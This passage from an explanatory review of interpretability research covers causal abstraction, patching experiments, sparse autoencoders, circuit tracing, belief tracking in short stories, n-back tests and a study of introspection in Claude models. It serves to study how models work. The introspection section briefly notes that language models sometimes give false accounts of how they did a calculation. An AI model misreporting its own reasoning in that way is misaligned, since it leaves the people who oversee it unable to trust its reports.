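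The direction in the last row comes from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. Probes trained on this text were poor overall at telling true statements from false ones, yet the direction had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because the true Spanish statements were also more probable than the false ones. If so, a researcher who saw only the size of the effect could mistake a direction that encodes probability for one that encodes truth.

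Ying and colleagues found a direction that could be read from a model's activations but that the model apparently did not use. They trained a general truth direction on all their data, and it separated true from false in every domain, but pushing activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse. Pushing along directions specific to one domain did improve the answers. They conclude that the general direction may play no causal part in whether the model answers truthfully.

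### Circuits and their faithfulness

A model's answer usually depends on many components working together. A circuit is a subset of these components that carries out most of the computation for a task. One well-known circuit lets a model continue a repeated pattern. In the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", attention heads called induction heads match the second "cat" to the first, attend to the word after the first, and raise the probability of "sat". Millière and Buckner point out that this mechanism does not depend on memorized statistics about which words follow "cat", so it can also work on sequences the model has never seen.

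To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how well the remaining components do the task. They express the result as faithfulness:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

The score might be the log probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit alone scores 2.9, and the model with everything ablated scores 0.5. Faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 removes the part of the score that the model gets when no component is doing anything specific to the input. Without the subtraction, the result would be 0.83. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if some of the ablated components lower the full model's score.

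Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is enough to do the task, whereas ablating a single component tests whether the full model needs that component. Faithfulness compares average scores, so it can hide large differences on individual items. If the full model scores 3.5 on each of two stories and the circuit scores 5 on one and 2 on the other, faithfulness is 1, although the circuit matches the model on neither story. Faithfulness also doesn't measure what the components compute, so a circuit that matched the model on every story could be either tracking beliefs or looking up similar stories.

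### Testing a proposed algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that researchers know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can write down every parameter and operation. They need a simpler description that still predicts what happens when they intervene. Causal abstraction is the claim that an algorithm is such a description. To test this claim, researchers match each variable in the algorithm to a place in the network, then make the same change in both. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the algorithm and the network should give the same answer after the change.

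For example, a network might take three numbers a, b and c and return (a + b) × c. The proposed algorithm computes the sum s = a + b, then multiplies it by c. For the original input 2, 3, 4, s is 5 and the answer is 20. For a counterfactual input 6, 1, 5, s is 7 and the answer is 35. The researcher runs the network on the original input but replaces the activations that are supposed to hold s with those from the counterfactual run. If the algorithm is right, the network should return 7 × 4 = 28. Neither input produces 28, so a network that returns it can't have just kept its original answer or copied the counterfactual one.

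Two other networks could answer every question correctly without computing a + b. One computes a × c + b × c, and the other stores the answer for every combination of three numbers. Patching has different effects in each network.

| How the network works | What the researcher patches | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds first | a + b: 7 in place of 5 | 28 |
| Multiplies first | a × c: 30 in place of 8 | 42 |
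| Multiplies first | b × c: 5 in place of 12 | 13 |
| Stores whole answers | The retrieved answer: 35 in place of 20 | 35 |

All three networks give the same answer to every input, so no behavioral control could tell them apart, but an intervention can. This limit of behavioral controls is a stronger reason to look inside a model than the difficulty of thinking of enough controls.

The researcher has to choose carefully where to patch. Replacing 2 and 3 with 6 and 1 at the input would make any of the networks answer 28, because the problem would then be (6 + 1) × 4. The test is informative only at a place beyond the input that holds the sum but no longer holds the two numbers separately. A network that stores whole answers has no such place, because it goes directly from the three numbers to the stored answer. Researchers can check a candidate place by testing whether a probe still recovers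 the two numbers from it.

One successful patch could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Patching is also called interchange intervention, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of trials in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If the network agrees with the algorithm in 72 of 80 trials, the accuracy is 72 / 80 = 0.9. If the trials are independent, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.95.

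Some of the agreements may be weak evidence. Suppose the two inputs have the same sum, such as 2 + 3 and 4 + 1, in 20 of the 80 trials. The algorithm predicts no change in those trials, so a patch that does nothing counts as a success. If all 20 were agreements, the network agreed in only 52 of the 60 trials where the algorithm predicted a change, or 0.87. It also matters whether the failures have something in common. A network that fails whenever the sum exceeds 10 may be using a different method for large numbers.

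*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) systematically examined where swaps fail to give the predicted result. The researchers studied BERT, an early transformer from Google, on a task that requires judging how two sentences are logically related. They took 1,000 examples that BERT had labeled correctly and tested swaps on all 1 million ordered pairs. For each step of a proposed logical algorithm, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the predicted result. They found sizable groups for almost all the steps, so the algorithm described BERT well on part of the task. Outside those groups, BERT may have reached its correct labels in some other way.

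Few descriptions of large models fit perfectly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as approximate causal abstraction. More recent work treats the degree of fit as a result in itself. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses interchange intervention accuracy to measure "faithfulness". This differs from the faithfulness ratio used for circuits, because a circuit can reproduce a model's score even if no one has proposed an algorithm for the circuit.

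### When a variable is spread over many neurons

In the arithmetic example, the sum was stored separately from other variables. Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also hold other variables. Suppose two neurons hold both the sum s and the number c, with n₁ = (s + c) / 2 and n₂ = (s − c) / 2. For the original input, s is 5 and c is 4, so the neurons have values 4.5 and 0.5. For the counterfactual input, s is 7 and c is 5, so they have values 6 and 1. Patching both neurons replaces c as well as s and gives an answer of 35. Patching only the first makes s 6.5 and c 5.5, which gives 35.75. Neither patch gives 28, the answer for s = 7 and c = 4, although the network computes the sum and uses it.

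The researcher can solve this by changing the coordinates to n₁ + n₂, which is the sum, and n₁ − n₂, which is c. If the researcher changes the sum to 7 and leaves c at 4, the neurons take the values 5.5 and 1.5, and the answer is 28. In a real network, researchers rotate the space of activations, patch some of the new coordinates, and rotate back. They usually find the rotation by training it until the patches produce the answers that the algorithm predicts.

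Training searches for a rotation that makes the algorithm succeed, so researchers need to measure accuracy on held-out pairs of inputs. They also need to limit the search's flexibility, because without such limits almost any algorithm can provably match almost any network.

### Sparse features and circuit tracing

All these tests require researchers to propose a variable first. Proposing one is easy for arithmetic, but the computation behind an answer about John may involve variables that nobody has thought of. Researchers therefore also look for variables without specifying them in advance.

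Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few items from a long list. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the list, and each one is the direction of a feature. The number fᵢ, which is never negative, says how active feature i is on this input, and b is a constant vector. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible over a large number of activations:

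(squared error of the approximation) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes activity so that only a few features are active at a time. The list can have many more entries than the activation has numbers, which suits networks that use overlapping directions to represent more properties than they have dimensions.

The autoencoder learns features without being given their meanings, so researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "France". The name is a hypothesis, as "truth" was for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and needs the same checks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. They also discuss recurring problems: some features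 never become active, some duplicate one another, and retraining from a different random start can produce different features.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic presented circuit tracing in 2025 as a way to show how one feature leads to another, which a list of features can't do. Researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It receives the same input as an MLP and learns to imitate the MLP's output with a few active features. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers then build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs and keeping the original attention heads.

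Researchers then draw a graph for a single prompt. They fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model's run on that prompt, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as a fixed error term. With these held constant, each feature's direct effect on a later feature is simple to calculate. At the same position, leaving out rescaling, it is

effect = (activity of the earlier feature) × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

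If the earlier feature has an activity of 2 and the dot product of the two features' directions is 0.6, the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the later feature's input. The graph connects the prompt's tokens to the active features, the error terms and the possible answers. Researchers remove the weakest connections to make it readable. For "The capital of France is", the graph might show features for France and for capitals feeding a third feature that raises the probability of "Paris".

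This graph describes the replacement model, which can reach the same answer as the original in a different way. Researchers therefore test the graph on the original model. They weaken a feature by subtracting its direction from the activations, or swap it for another, and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. If swapping the France feature for a Germany feature changes the answer to "Berlin", the graph is right about that connection. This is an intervention like patching, but researchers use the graph to choose which one to try. That could help them find a rival explanation they had overlooked, because a graph may contain a step that nobody had proposed.

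The fixed attention weights are a serious limitation for a false-belief story. The graph can show that information about the basket reached the final position, but it doesn't explain why an attention head attended to the basket and not the box, which may be where the model takes John's absence into account. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a general claim about how a model handles such stories needs many graphs, or an intervention that works across many stories.

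Barez and colleagues argue that the field still lacks a standard way to evaluate claims about mechanisms, and propose a common framework. They consider it an open question whether current methods can catch the failures that behavioral tests miss, and discuss how to use mechanistic and behavioral evidence together.

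## Belief tracking in short stories

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) made the most complete attempt to apply causal abstraction to a theory-of-mind task. They asked whether language models answer questions about beliefs by a systematic procedure or by superficial statistical association. They tested, layer by layer, whether Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct follows a proposed algorithm.

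### The stories and the models

Patching works best with pairs of stories that differ in one respect, and existing tests rarely allow this. In one published story about a gate and a flood, changing only whether the gate opens makes the rest of the story stop making sense. Prakash and colleagues therefore built their own set, CausalToM, from four templates and lists of 103 names, 21 objects and 23 states. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must then say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers.

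One template gives no information about who sees what. The other three add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Instructions before each story tell the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and that it should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container. So if Bob can't observe Carla's actions, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

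Only three of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tested got more than 80% right both with and without the visibility sentences. The table compares these three with one that did not.

| Model | No visibility sentences | Visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35% | 9% |

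They did their main experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and repeated them on the other two successful models. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly.

### Two lookbacks

In the proposed algorithm, the model begins by giving each character, container and drink a tag, which Prakash and colleagues call an ordering ID, for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. The tag doesn't depend on the word, so Carla would have Bob's tag in a story that began with her.

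The model then uses the tags in an operation called a lookback. It copies the same information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word beside something worth retrieving, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later position. An attention head at the later position computes its query from the pointer, and its key for the earlier word from the address. The weight it puts on each earlier position is proportional to

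exp(query · key / √d)

where d is the length of the query vector. Because the pointer matches the address, their product is large. If the number in brackets were 6 at the matching word and 1 at the only alternative, the head would put e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) ≈ 99% of its weight on the match and bring that word's payload forward.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model needs two lookbacks to answer it.

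1. In the binding lookback, the word "coffee" carries the tags of Carla and the cup as an address, and its own tag as the payload. The question supplies a pointer to the second character and the second container. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the last position in the prompt receives the tag for the second drink.
2. In the answer lookback, that tag becomes a pointer. It matches the copy at "coffee", and the last position receives the word itself.

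The model processes the story before it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that it is therefore more useful for the model to label information for later retrieval than to try to answer every question that might follow.

### An answer that neither story gives

Their clearest experiment tests the second step. For the original story, given above, the model answers "coffee". The counterfactual story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues ran the model on the original story but replaced the activations at the last token, a colon, with those from the counterfactual.

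If those activations already contain the answer, the model should output "tea". If they contain only a tag for the first drink, the model should retrieve the first drink in the story it is processing and output "beer", which is wrong for both inputs, like 28 in the earlier arithmetic example.

Patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". Patching after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to hold a reference to the answer for almost twenty layers and to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56. A result of 80 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of about 95%, but a network that stored whole answers should not output "beer" when any layer is patched.

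To narrow down what the patch carried over, Prakash and colleagues also patched only part of each activation, using the formula

new activation = P × counterfactual activation + (I − P) × original activation

Here P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along a few chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. The choice of directions was trained on 80 pairs of stories and checked on another 80. Patching only the part that P keeps gave the same pattern.

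To test the binding lookback, they used a counterfactual story with the same people, containers and drinks but the two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the counterfactual story. The words stayed the same and only their tags should have changed, yet the answer switched from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

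The algorithm also predicts that some patches will have no effect. The address and the pointer are both copied from the tags at the names and containers in the story. If researchers swap those tags, both copies change together, so they still match and lead to the same drink. If researchers also freeze the activations at the drinks, only the pointer changes, and it should lead to the other drink. The answer switched at layers 20 to 34 when those activations were frozen, but did not switch reliably without freezing.

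### When one character can see another

The visibility sentences require more of the model, because a character can now have a belief about a container that someone else filled. Prakash and colleagues started with stories in which the character in the question can't see the other character, so the answer is "unknown". They then patched in activations from stories in which the character can see the other, and checked whether the model named the drink.

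Patching the visibility sentences worked at layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and what follows it worked only after layer 31. In between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together worked from layer 10 onward. Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a third lookback. At those layers, the visibility sentence and the question each hold a copy of a visibility tag, so patching only one leaves copies that don't match.

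They could not determine what this lookback retrieves. They suspect it retrieves the ordering ID of the observed character, which would let the model look up what that character did. The patch worked less well when they stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, including the one about the observed character, which supports this explanation. But the lookback could instead retrieve a cruder signal that lets the model ignore who filled the container and report what is in it. With two characters, both explanations predict the same answers.

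Stories with three characters could test whether a model tracks who sees whom or uses a cruder signal, since Bob might see Carla but not a third person. None of the three models consistently solved these stories. A crude signal would produce such failures, but so might the stories' greater length and complexity. When the stories had no visibility sentences, all three models handled three characters, and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the binding and answer lookbacks worked as they had with two.

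This uncertainty seriously weakens the case for belief tracking. Without visibility sentences, a model needs only a record of who filled what. The visibility step would require it to infer what a character knows from what that character saw, and the experiments explain this step least well.

### Other stories and other models

Prakash and colleagues also tried BigToM, a set of more varied stories by Gandhi and colleagues. In one of them, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions, but in others she misses it and falsely believes the pitcher still holds oat milk. The table gives the layers at which each patch had the predicted effect in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

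| What the patch replaces | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the answer, at the last token | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| The answer itself, at the last token | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question only | after 31 | after 26 |

The similarity suggests that the model handles both sets in the same way, but Prakash and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because they could not run all the experiments on BigToM's stories. They also found that the model encodes the reference to the answer along very different directions in the two sets. The same algorithm may describe how the model handles both sets, but a direction found in one may not control the answers in the other.

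The experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct point to the same lookbacks, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Prakash and colleagues lacked the computing power to do more than patch whole activations in these two models, so it is less certain what the patches carried over.

### Which alternative routes remain

The experiments make several other ways of reaching the answer very unlikely for the stories they cover. A model that recalled a stored answer would not switch to "beer", and one that answered "coffee" because coffee goes with cups would not change its answer when only the order tags changed. Patching did not rule out a lookup of remembered stories in the earlier invented example, but here the lookup can't simply return the answer from the closest match, because the patched model takes its answer from the current story. These results are strong evidence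 for a systematic procedure, at least when the visibility sentences are absent.

But the procedure may not track beliefs. In every story without visibility sentences, a model can answer correctly by finding the sentence in which the character fills the container and naming the drink, or by answering "unknown" if there is no such sentence. The two lookbacks are one way to carry out this rule. A model could use the same lookbacks to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which is a question about an event. The experiments therefore don't distinguish tracking what Carla believes from remembering what she did.

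The visibility sentences add only a second rule, that a character who observes an action should count as knowing about it. The instructions state this rule, so a model can succeed by following them. In CausalToM, nobody changes a container's contents after it is filled, so a character has either a true belief about them or no belief. Prakash and colleagues say their mechanism handles false beliefs, but the evidence for that comes only from BigToM.

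The stories are also so uniform that tags for "first" and "second" are enough. Every story has two similar sentences, each with one character, one container and one drink. A model might use a different method for a novel, where a character may learn something in one chapter, forget it in another and hear a lie in a third.

Leaving out the failed items limits the conclusion further. Studying correct answers makes sense for explaining how a model gets answers right, but interpreting the score also requires knowing what happened in the 5% to 8% of cases that Llama-3-70B-Instruct got wrong. The lookbacks may have retrieved the wrong drink, which would be an error in carrying out the procedure. Or the model may have used some other method, which would mean that it doesn't always use lookbacks.

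### Belief and reality

A better test of whether a mechanism concerns beliefs is to compare questions about belief with questions about reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They tested Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and used a trained search to look for the directions that control each kind of answer.

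They found two mechanisms in different places. The first, which they call a value slot, holds a color. Directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with about 85–95% of their original effect, and the reverse was also true. So the slot doesn't separate belief from reality.

The second, which they call a router, acts at the end of the question and selects which color the model reports. When the question doesn't specify belief or reality, the models usually give the real color. Steele and colleagues took the router's part of the activation from a text about someone's belief concerning a different object of a different color, and inserted it into such a question. The model then always gave the color Anna believes the cup to be, never the color from the other text. Another router switched answers from belief to reality. Using one router in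 place of the other had at most 28% of the effect.

The researchers also removed the routers while the model answered normally. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The removal test matters because patching a direction found by training may produce the right answers even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

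In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, patching located the choice between belief and reality at the question. A probe alone could have wrongly suggested that the model separates the two at the color word, because a probe there classified with perfect accuracy whether the color came from the clause about belief or the one about reality.

Other items required the model to infer the belief. Two people paint a cup different colors, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter she sees changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief directly, adding information about what the character saw almost never changed the answer. Directions trained on one kind of belief also controlled the other, so stated and inferred beliefs appear to end up in the same slot. Steele and colleagues propose that the model infers beliefs through a lookback like the one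 Prakash and colleagues found. But they tested that step only by changing the text, which is a behavioral control, and have not located it inside the model.

They used only a few simple templates, and one of their checks on the router method failed in the Qwen models. They also tested only answers about what someone thinks, not predictions of what that person will do.

### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

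The router separates belief from reality, so it is a better candidate than the lookbacks for a mechanism specific to beliefs. But beliefs aren't the only thing that can differ from reality. A cup can be blue in a painting and red on the table, or blue yesterday and red today. In a companion study, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether directions that control one of these contexts also control the others. They measured this as

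(effect on another context − effect of random directions) / (effect on the original context − effect of random directions)

A value of 0 means no more than a random effect, and 1 means full control. The threshold for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was 0.7. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Belief differed from the other contexts no more than they differed from one another.

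These results apply mainly to beliefs that the text states outright. Qwen2.5-3B failed the earlier test of inferring what Carol thinks from what she saw, because its answers depended too much on which painter came last. It therefore can't be used to test whether a special mechanism supports such inferences. In one experiment on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, directions trained on inferred beliefs gave almost complete control over inferred painting colors, with a transfer of 0.996. This suggests that even the result of the inference has a general format, but it is a single result from one model.

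The companion study also gives a reason not to treat a model's answer to a question about belief as the belief itself. Each model read that an object had a certain color, and read a rule that assigned some colors to Anna and others to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions that always changed the color the model reported never changed the person it chose under the rule. In Falcon3-3B, they changed the person about half the time. In both models, other directions controlled the choice of person. If something similar happens with beliefs, patching what a model says Carla believes might not change its prediction of what she will do. Psychologists credit people with theory of mind partly because they use beliefs to predict actions, so researchers would need to test both the reported belief and the predicted action.

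### Other attempts to find beliefs inside models

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did test predictions of action in an earlier study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct as it processed BigToM stories. Many heads encoded whether a statement was true in the story. A smaller group in the middle layers also encoded whether the main character would think it true, which the probes decoded with over 80% accuracy.

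Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations toward the case in which the character believes a false statement. The table gives the results for questions about belief. "Both" means the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story correctly.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
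| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random directions had little effect, so these particular directions do matter to the answers. But pushing a model toward whichever answer departs from reality would also improve its answers about false beliefs and worsen those about true ones. DeepSeek's results look much like this, since the share of stories for which it got both versions right hardly changed. Mistral's share nearly doubled. Mistral may already have distinguished the two versions but favored the answer matching reality so strongly that the difference rarely affected its answers.

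The same directions had a smaller effect on predictions of action. In Mistral, they raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 30% to 40%. This is some evidence that both kinds of question rely on the same representation, though it doesn't show that the representation is used only for beliefs.

*CoSToM* (2026) presents a more flexible way of reading mental states from activations. One copy of a model reads a dialogue, then a second copy receives the first copy's activations and answers a question about someone's beliefs, desires or intentions. Because the second copy is a whole language model, it might itself work out the belief, just as a powerful probe could work out the Othello board.

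Evidence from other methods also points toward shared mechanisms. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identifies a very small set of parameters that affect performance on theory-of-mind tasks, but these parameters also affect how well a model locates information in its context and understands language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) argues that language models use some of the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words).

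The best candidate for an exception comes from *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms in other models. In Pythia and OLMo, the system found different attention heads for general knowledge, personal beliefs and beliefs attributed to someone else, and ablations supported these roles. But the separate routers for belief and reality also looked specialized until Steele and colleagues tested them with paintings and hypotheticals. To show that a head is specific to attributed beliefs, researchers would have to remove it and find that the model still tracks what a painting shows or what was true yesterday. No mechanism in these studies has yet passed such a test. A general mechanism might still count as mindreading, depending on what mindreading requires.

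## Working memory, abstract rules and self-report

The studies of belief tracking tried to explain right answers, but wrong answers can also mislead. One dispute about wrong answers concerns the n-back task, a common test of human working memory. The subject sees letters one at a time and must say whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. In the sequence k, a, k, the last letter is a match in the 2-back task but not in the 1-back task.

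### A memory limit or a misunderstood task

Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's performance on the n-back task fell sharply as n rose from 1 to 3, and concluded that the model has a working memory limit of about three items, much like people. But similar scores are weak evidence of a similar cause. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) give the example of Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur sometimes predicts these choices accurately without any information about the experiment's task, which no person could do.

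In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) gave Gong and colleagues' letter sequences to GPT-3.5 and seven open-weight models. After instructions and a worked example, each model had to name the letter it identified as n steps back, in an answer such as "k and a are different". The table shows how often four of the models named the right letter.

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
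|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen 1.5 14B made the same mistake almost every time, naming the letter one step back. A person who did this would have misunderstood the instructions. Hu and Lewis also corrected the model after each of ten short practice sequences, but it never got two in a row right.

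Gemma 2 27B made a different kind of error. It began a 2-back sequence correctly but was mostly doing the 1-back task by the second half. When Hu and Lewis filled its earlier answers with 1-back errors, it became more likely to keep making them. A fixed memory limit would not predict this drift, because the task requires looking back two letters throughout. GPT-3.5 drifted similarly.

Hu and Lewis conclude only that misunderstanding the task, or losing track of it, explains part of the poor performance. Some of their results still look like a memory limit. In the 9-back task, Llama 3.1 70B assigned higher probability to 9-back answers than to answers for any other version, so it was apparently attempting the right task, but it gave the right letter only 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when the model worked through easier versions first. Any limit that remains may not resemble the human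 one, because the letters stay in the model's input, where attention heads can read them at any time. The difficulty would be finding the right letter rather than retaining it.

All this evidence comes from the models' answers and the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. Hu and Lewis also measured how much weight each attention head put on the right letter when the model named a letter. The highest average weight for any head in any sequence was 72% in Qwen 2 72B, which got 81% right in the 2-back task, and 39% in Qwen 1.5 14B. The difference between the Qwen models fits the idea that better models attend more to the right letter, but Llama 3.1 70B did better than both and its highest average was only 8.5%.

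Even the contrast between the two Qwen models fits both explanations. A model doing the 1-back task would put little attention weight on the letter two steps back, but so would a model doing the 2-back task that failed to retrieve that letter. Hu and Lewis did not intervene on the attention heads, so their results also don't show whether the weights affect the answers. Their attention analysis therefore adds little to the case against Gong and colleagues, which rests on the pattern of errors.

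### Rules that apply to any word

Interventions contributed more to a study of abstract rules. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a type of task psychologists had given to seven-month-old infants. The model reads two complete examples of a pattern and must finish a third, as in "cup tree cup, dog sand dog, lamp rope". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "lamp". If the examples were "cup tree tree" and "dog sand sand", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "rope". Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so remembering which words go together doesn't help. Llama3-70B got 95% right.

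They propose that the model finds the answer in three stages.

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each complete example with the two before it and attend to the one that matches. They bring forward that word's position in the example, not the word itself. This marks the third word as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the third words of the complete examples and predict whether the next word should be an A or a B.
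3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues patched activations between pairs of prompts like these:

- "cup tree cup, dog sand dog, lamp rope"
- "tree cup cup, sand dog dog, rope lamp"

The correct answer to both prompts is "lamp". The third word of each complete example is also the same in both, but its role differs: "cup" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. If the patch carries over the role, the model should apply the ABB pattern to the first prompt and answer "rope", which is wrong for both prompts. The "beer" answer in the belief-tracking experiments follows the same logic.

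They measured the effect with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

effect = (logit of "rope" − logit of "lamp", after patching) − (the same difference before patching)

The effects appeared at the layers and positions that the proposal predicts. They were concentrated at the third words in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. A separate test, in which the patch should carry over a particular word, located the retrieval heads in later layers. But a patch can have an effect on this measure without changing the answer. If "lamp" led by 6 before patching and by 1 afterward, the effect would be 5, but the model would still answer "lamp". Prakash and colleagues used a stricter test, counting how often the answer switched.

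Yang and colleagues also removed heads one type at a time, starting with those that had the largest effect. For each of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same drop. The model therefore depends on these heads for the task, but the experiment doesn't show that the heads are used only for rules of this kind. The symbolic induction heads are largely the same as heads that other researchers had found to represent whatever task the examples in a prompt illustrate (the correlation between the two measures was 0.82).

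The mechanism does an important part of what people mean by symbol processing, since the same role can attach to any word and changing the role affects the answer as predicted. But the two rules differ only in whether to repeat the first or the second word, so a tag for "first" or "second" is enough to follow them. Symbols in logic or a programming language can also enter into many different operations and combine into larger expressions, which Yang and colleagues did not test. Whether the mechanism counts as symbolic depends on whether a symbol must do these things too.

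The roles are also not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two types of head across prompts and found that words with the same role produced similar outputs, but identical words with different roles also did to some extent. The researchers conclude that the model carries out the procedure only approximately, and suggest this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. Because people also reason better about some subjects than others, the researchers don't regard this as a reason to deny that the mechanism is symbolic.

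A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), suggests that the later stages can take another form. It reports that transformers trained from scratch on such a task also developed symbol abstraction heads, which inferred the rule. But the models then applied the rule by rotating their activations, which differs from how Yang and colleagues describe the later stages in Llama3-70B.

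### Asking a model about its own activations

Self-reports pose a harder problem because testers usually have nothing to compare them with. Language models are trained on many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, so they can produce convincing self-reports without examining anything. They also sometimes give a false account of how they did a calculation.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made such reports checkable by creating the state that the model was supposed to report. To get a vector for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for prompts about other words. The model then read that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, and had to say whether it noticed one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey injected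 the concept while the model responded:

new activation = original activation + strength × concept vector

The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so any increase in how often the model reports a thought must come from the changed activations. But the increase could occur without introspection, because adding a vector for "dust" also makes a model more likely to talk about dust. Lindsey therefore first asked whether the model noticed anything, since being more likely to say "dust" doesn't by itself change the answer from "no" to "yes". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. This requirement also prevented the model from detecting the injection by reading its own answer.

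Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, gave many false alarms.

Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, using unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. Yes answers didn't increase, but these questions weren't about the model itself. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, although only 2 of the 50 responses suggested that it recognized the injected concept. So an injection can make the model more likely to say that something is unusual even when it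 can't say what.

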